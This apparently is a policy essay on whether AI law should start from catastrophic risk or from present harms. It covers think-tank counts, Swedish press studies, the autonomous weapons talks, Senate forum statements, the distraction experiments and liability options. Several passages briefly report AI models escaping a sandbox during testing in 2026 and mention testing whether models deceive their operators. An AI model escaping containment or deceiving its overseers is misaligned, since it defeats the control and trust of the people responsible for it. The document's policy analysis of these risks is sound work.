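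The think tank also counted the topics mentioned in 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. About 7% discussed loss of control in some form, and fewer than 1% explicitly discussed a threat to human existence. These figures are easier to check than the author's impressions of meetings, and they suggest that most groups outside government did not raise the researchers' worst fear either.

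Evidence from Sweden concerns public debate, not what legislators say in parliament. Bruinsma and colleagues searched newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion articles that were mainly about AI. They divided the articles among three readers, who classified each by its main argument. That argument concerned a short-term risk in 31 articles, a long-term or existential risk in 11, and no risk in 32.

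Politicians wrote none of the 11, but they wrote only 12 or 14 of all the articles (the paper's totals don't agree). If the 11 had been spread at random among all the authors, there would have been about a one-in-ten chance that none came from a politician. Newspaper editors also choose which articles to print, and Swedish politicians may have written little about regulation because the EU was already handling it.

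None of the articles by computer scientists was about long-term risk. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of the articles on that subject, and one mathematician wrote four of them. In Swedish newspapers, at least, the division over extinction was between academic disciplines as well as between researchers and politicians.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Many people who want an international ban on superintelligence point to earlier treaties. Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer within two years. In fact it took until 2009 for every country to join. The talks on autonomous weapons are a closer comparison because they also concern AI that rival powers want to build.

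These talks have advantages that campaigns against superintelligence lack. The danger that a machine may choose and kill a person without a human decision is easy to explain. The issue also has an established forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members agreed in November 2013 to discuss it. They had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army used them widely. But those lasers were a narrow type of weapon that armies could do without, while autonomy could improve almost everything an army uses.

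The forum works by consensus, so a few governments can delay the rest. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with Russia opposed, but the vote could not compel governments to negotiate a treaty.

Governments meeting in Geneva finally agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, the Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have yet to decide whether it will be legally binding.

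## Is catastrophic risk or familiar harm the better basis for law?

People who agree about how likely an AI catastrophe is can still disagree about whether legislators should address it first. Senators received written statements on both sides at Chuck Schumer's "doomsday" forum in December 2023. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI systems, and that Congress couldn't "use the same playbook we've used for the last fifty years". *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (Haven, 2023) recommended that Congress begin with the harms AI was already doing to Americans. Haven headed Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) said that AI posed both immediate and long-term risks, but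 not which the Senate should address first.

### The case for starting from catastrophe

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of extinction warnings, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 0.01% chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 deaths on average, a number few laws deal with.

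But legislators can't tell from the size of the stakes which law would reduce the risk. An American pause might make extinction less likely, or it might let a less careful country take the lead and make extinction more likely. If a law could either raise or lower the probability, those 800,000 deaths are a reason both for and against passing it.

Earlier scares also give some reason for doubt. Omaar (2023), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, reminded the senators that people had feared the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She thought halting the research would have been misguided. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists could check whether the collider was safe. For billions of years, cosmic rays have hit the Earth with more energy than the collider produces, without destroying it. Nobody has a comparable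 test for superintelligence. Omaar still concluded that policymakers can't know which experts are right and have to prepare for the risk. She suggested an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would define AGI, test for it and plan a response.

Another argument for basing law on catastrophic risk is that there may be no second chance. Aviation law improved because investigators studied crashes, but nobody would be left to study an extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses a good objection from the AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors. Richards and his co-authors think people would have many chances to stop a dangerous system, since it would depend on them for electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without human labour. They also think it couldn't kill large numbers of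 people without access to weapons or laboratories. This makes a sudden, unstoppable disaster seem less likely. But people can use those chances only if somebody has the information and authority to act, so a person who accepts the objection could still want laws on testing and access.

Finally, lawmaking may be too slow to start only after a catastrophe. The EU took more than five years to get from its first draft of the AI Act to fines for developers of general-purpose models. But the Act is also evidence for waiting, because legislators who act before they understand a technology can easily regulate the wrong thing. The first draft came before ChatGPT and suited it badly.

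### The case for starting from familiar harms

Haven's argument rests partly on evidence. She could point to wrongful arrests, racially biased medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about benefits, but she considered hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". She wrote that politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war already knew what nuclear weapons did to people.

This standard is flawed because an unprecedented harm cannot meet it until it has happened. Researchers can, however, test some steps of the argument for catastrophic risk, such as whether a model will deceive its operators or escape a sandbox. OpenAI's models escaped one in 2026, so Haven's statement that there was "no empirical evidence" for prioritizing uncontrollable AI is harder to defend now than it was in 2023. The breach is still far from evidence that AI could cause human extinction.

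She also wanted Congress to build on federal agencies' existing powers. An agency that already has investigators, lawyers and precedents can act sooner than a new one. Haven expected mandatory testing and reporting to reveal new dangers as well as old ones, citing researchers who had discovered that generative AI could help create poisons. Bourgon would presumably reply that existing agencies wait for a product, a victim or a complaint, and that the most dangerous system might never reach the market.

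Another argument for focusing on familiar harm is accountability, since people whom AI has already harmed can ask their representatives for help. Haven wrote that most Americans worry about hiring, health care and privacy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise concluded that the public responds more to jobs, relationships and mental health than to extinction. But the possible victims of a catastrophe are constituents too, and voters' worries are poor evidence of how large a danger is. Politicians already have more to gain from visible relief than from invisible prevention, so a law based only on what constituents ask for would probably neglect rare disasters. Haven could fairly answer that benefit claimants and people wrongly arrested don't have much political influence either.

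### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. Tim van Erven, the machine learning researcher who regretted answering the AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction was a "smokescreen" for more urgent issues.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk makes people worry less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real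 headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction theory were right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The p-values below are adjusted for the many hypotheses tested.

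| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
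| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result suggests distraction, and it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. It disappeared when the researchers repeated the question with more people. In the third experiment, participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people indifferent to bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about legislatures. Participants can rate both dangers as serious without choosing between them, while a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose. Reading five headlines is also very different from being exposed to years of news coverage and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave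 open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Legislatures' actions give only limited support to the institutional version of the charge. *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* counts three of Schumer's nine forums as dealing with ordinary harms and three with benefits, while existential risk got at most part of the last two. Congress later passed a law on fake intimate images but none that restricts advanced AI. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* asserts that security and misuse get immediate policy attention while fairness and jobs get far less. That roughly fits the federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied, but state committees mentioned discrimination nearly four times as often as cyberattacks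 and weapons.

Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction argument largely unsupported. They point out that Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same year he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but they concede that there may be some tradeoffs. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. We also can't tell from their examples how many more laws on present harms legislators would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

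Economic growth may have mattered more to legislators than either kind of risk. The road map from Schumer's group asked for $32 billion in spending, which he described as a way to cement American dominance in AI. Fortune's *Senate AI group punts on regulation while urging the government to spend* (2024) reports that an AI ethicist who took part in the forums felt "betrayed". The road map hardly mentioned existential risk either, so people who feared a catastrophe had much the same reason to complain.

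### Does fear of catastrophe help large companies?

Critics who think companies stress catastrophic risk out of self-interest disagree about whether those companies want regulation. Timnit Gebru and the *Nature* editorial suggest that companies talk about future machines to avoid rules on the products they sell now. Andrew Ng thinks large companies want strict rules because these would hurt their competitors. Business Insider quotes him as saying that some "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and are therefore spreading fear of extinction.

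Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, presented Ng's version of the argument to the Senate forum. Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that "incumbent behemoths" would exploit licensing and calls for restraint to push start-ups aside. He also made the distraction charge, naming cybersecurity and consumer data as the neglected problems. Omaar, in her statement to the same forum, objected to phrases such as "God-like AI" because she thought they polarised the debate, but she did not accuse large companies of profiting from them.

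Casado has a point about costs. A licence that takes ten lawyers and a year to obtain is a nuisance for Google but may put a twelve-person company out of business. However, his firm invests in start-ups, and he was one of the most forceful opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," he said afterwards, according to Fortune (2024). He also wrongly assured senators in his statement that the industry had solved the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions.

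That California bill is a useful test of Ng's theory because it applied only to developers of the most expensive models. If rules on catastrophe benefited the largest companies, those companies should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it cautious support only after amendments. The companies may, however, prefer a weaker rule that they can write themselves, and the White House pledge of 2026 contained little that they weren't already doing.

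Geoffrey Hinton answered Ng by pointing to his own departure from Google, and Elon Musk replied that the risk came from supercomputers costing billions of dollars, not from a start-up in a garage (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Hinton's reply is more convincing, since Musk had an AI company of his own. Swoboda and colleagues add that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products, and that OpenAI employees accused the company of using restrictive agreements to stop them from warning regulators. An industry that wanted to spread fear would have little reason to stop such warnings.

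Dominant companies can also benefit when regulation is delayed, as Fortune observed about the Senate road map. Legislators who ask only who gains will find an interested party behind every option, including doing nothing. They could learn more by checking whom a rule would exempt, what it would cost a small developer, and whether it would allow open models.

### Can existing law cover catastrophic risk?

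Legislators could compromise by treating catastrophic risk as an extreme case of problems that the law already covers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) separates the harm a law addresses from how the law intervenes and whom it targets. Two legislators who disagree about extinction risk could therefore support the same rule on hacking.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A criminal who sends an AI agent to attack hospitals has that intention, even if he then loses control of the agent. But if a company's model breaks into another company's systems during a test and nobody intended it to, prosecutors would struggle to identify an offender. Incident reporting could fill part of this gap, but the EU's reporting rules are unclear. Perhaps partly for that reason, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident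 involving RubyGems, a code-sharing service, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

American biosecurity rules require laboratories to register with the government before they keep any pathogen or toxin on an official list, and the FBI checks the people who will handle them. The rules make it harder for a terrorist to steal a known pathogen, but they don't cover a chatbot that gives instructions or a new pathogen that isn't on the list. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than known ones.

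**Liability.** Victims can sue a developer who failed to take reasonable care, though this is often hard to prove. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls the largest harms "practically non-compensable" because nobody can sue after an extinction, and no company or insurer could pay for a million deaths. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes liability without proof of negligence, larger punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

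Punitive damages could make a company pay for a catastrophe it risked but did not cause. Suppose an AI system does $50 million of damage, and the same conduct had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, those deaths would cost $10 trillion, so the expected cost of the risk was $1 billion. Adding that to the $50 million in damages would give other developers a strong reason to be careful. But a jury would have to estimate a probability on which the leading experts disagree by a factor of thousands.

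The Institute for Law & AI considers liability particularly promising for extreme risks because nobody knows enough yet to write detailed safety rules. But California's Senate Bill 53, unlike its vetoed predecessor, does not focus on liability, as *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* points out (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). The bill's penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computers.

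Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires governments to check whether a new weapon would break international law. A careful review might stop an army from using a drone that can't tell soldiers from civilians. But these reviews don't cover weapons made by terrorists, or a general-purpose AI model that nobody has yet made part of a weapon. The United States has not joined the protocol, though the Pentagon does its own legal reviews.

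| Rule | A terrorist uses AI to make a pathogen | A criminal can't stop his AI agent from attacking hospitals | A model escapes during a company's tests | People gradually hand over decisions to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime statute | No | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Pathogen registration | If the pathogen is on the list | No | No | No |
| Negligence law | If the developer was careless and can pay | If someone careless can pay | For damage to others | Hardly ever |
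| Weapons review | No | No | Only if the model is part of a weapon | Only for weapons |

The compromise works better for misuse than for loss of control, because most of these rules depend on a person with bad intentions, a listed substance or a weapon. A model that escapes during testing may involve none of them. To cover that case, Congress would need a rule about model development itself, as several pending bills propose. Gradual loss of control is even harder to regulate, since each decision to delegate to AI might be legal and sensible at the time.

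### What experts think of the legal options

In the RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to assess 11 categories of measures. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see what the group thinks and then answer again, and held three rounds in January and February 2025.

| The panel's rating | Measures |
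|---|---|
| Most promising | Incentives to find and disclose risks; voluntary safety standards |
| Uncertain desirability and feasibility | Most of the 11 categories |
| Least promising | Mandatory audits; mandatory safety standards; government restrictions on particular actors |

The experts also thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and they grew more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds. President Trump revoked the Biden order on AI during the same weeks, which may partly explain this. The experts answered more than a year before the security incidents and elections of 2026.

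Another group of experts was much keener on audits. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), more than 60% agreed, for each of four kinds of risk, that outside audits before release would be effective. The same was true of incident reporting and pre-release risk assessments. These results conflict with the RAND panel's less than they seem to, because this survey asked whether a measure would reduce risk and was technically feasible, while the RAND panel also considered whether it was desirable and could realistically happen. A mandatory audit might work well and still have no chance of passing a particular Congress. Legislators should be careful with the RAND ratings because they help decide what is politically feasible.

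A reckless company can ignore a voluntary standard, which is an obvious weakness in the measures the panel preferred. Romanosky and colleagues suggest strengthening disclosure with legal safe harbours for researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) explains that companies implicitly threaten to ban outsiders who demonstrate flaws in their systems. A safe harbour would protect people who test those systems in good faith. Haven and Bourgon could both support this, because it would cover testing for racial bias as well as testing whether a model helps to make weapons. It would not, however, oblige companies to fix the flaws that testers found.
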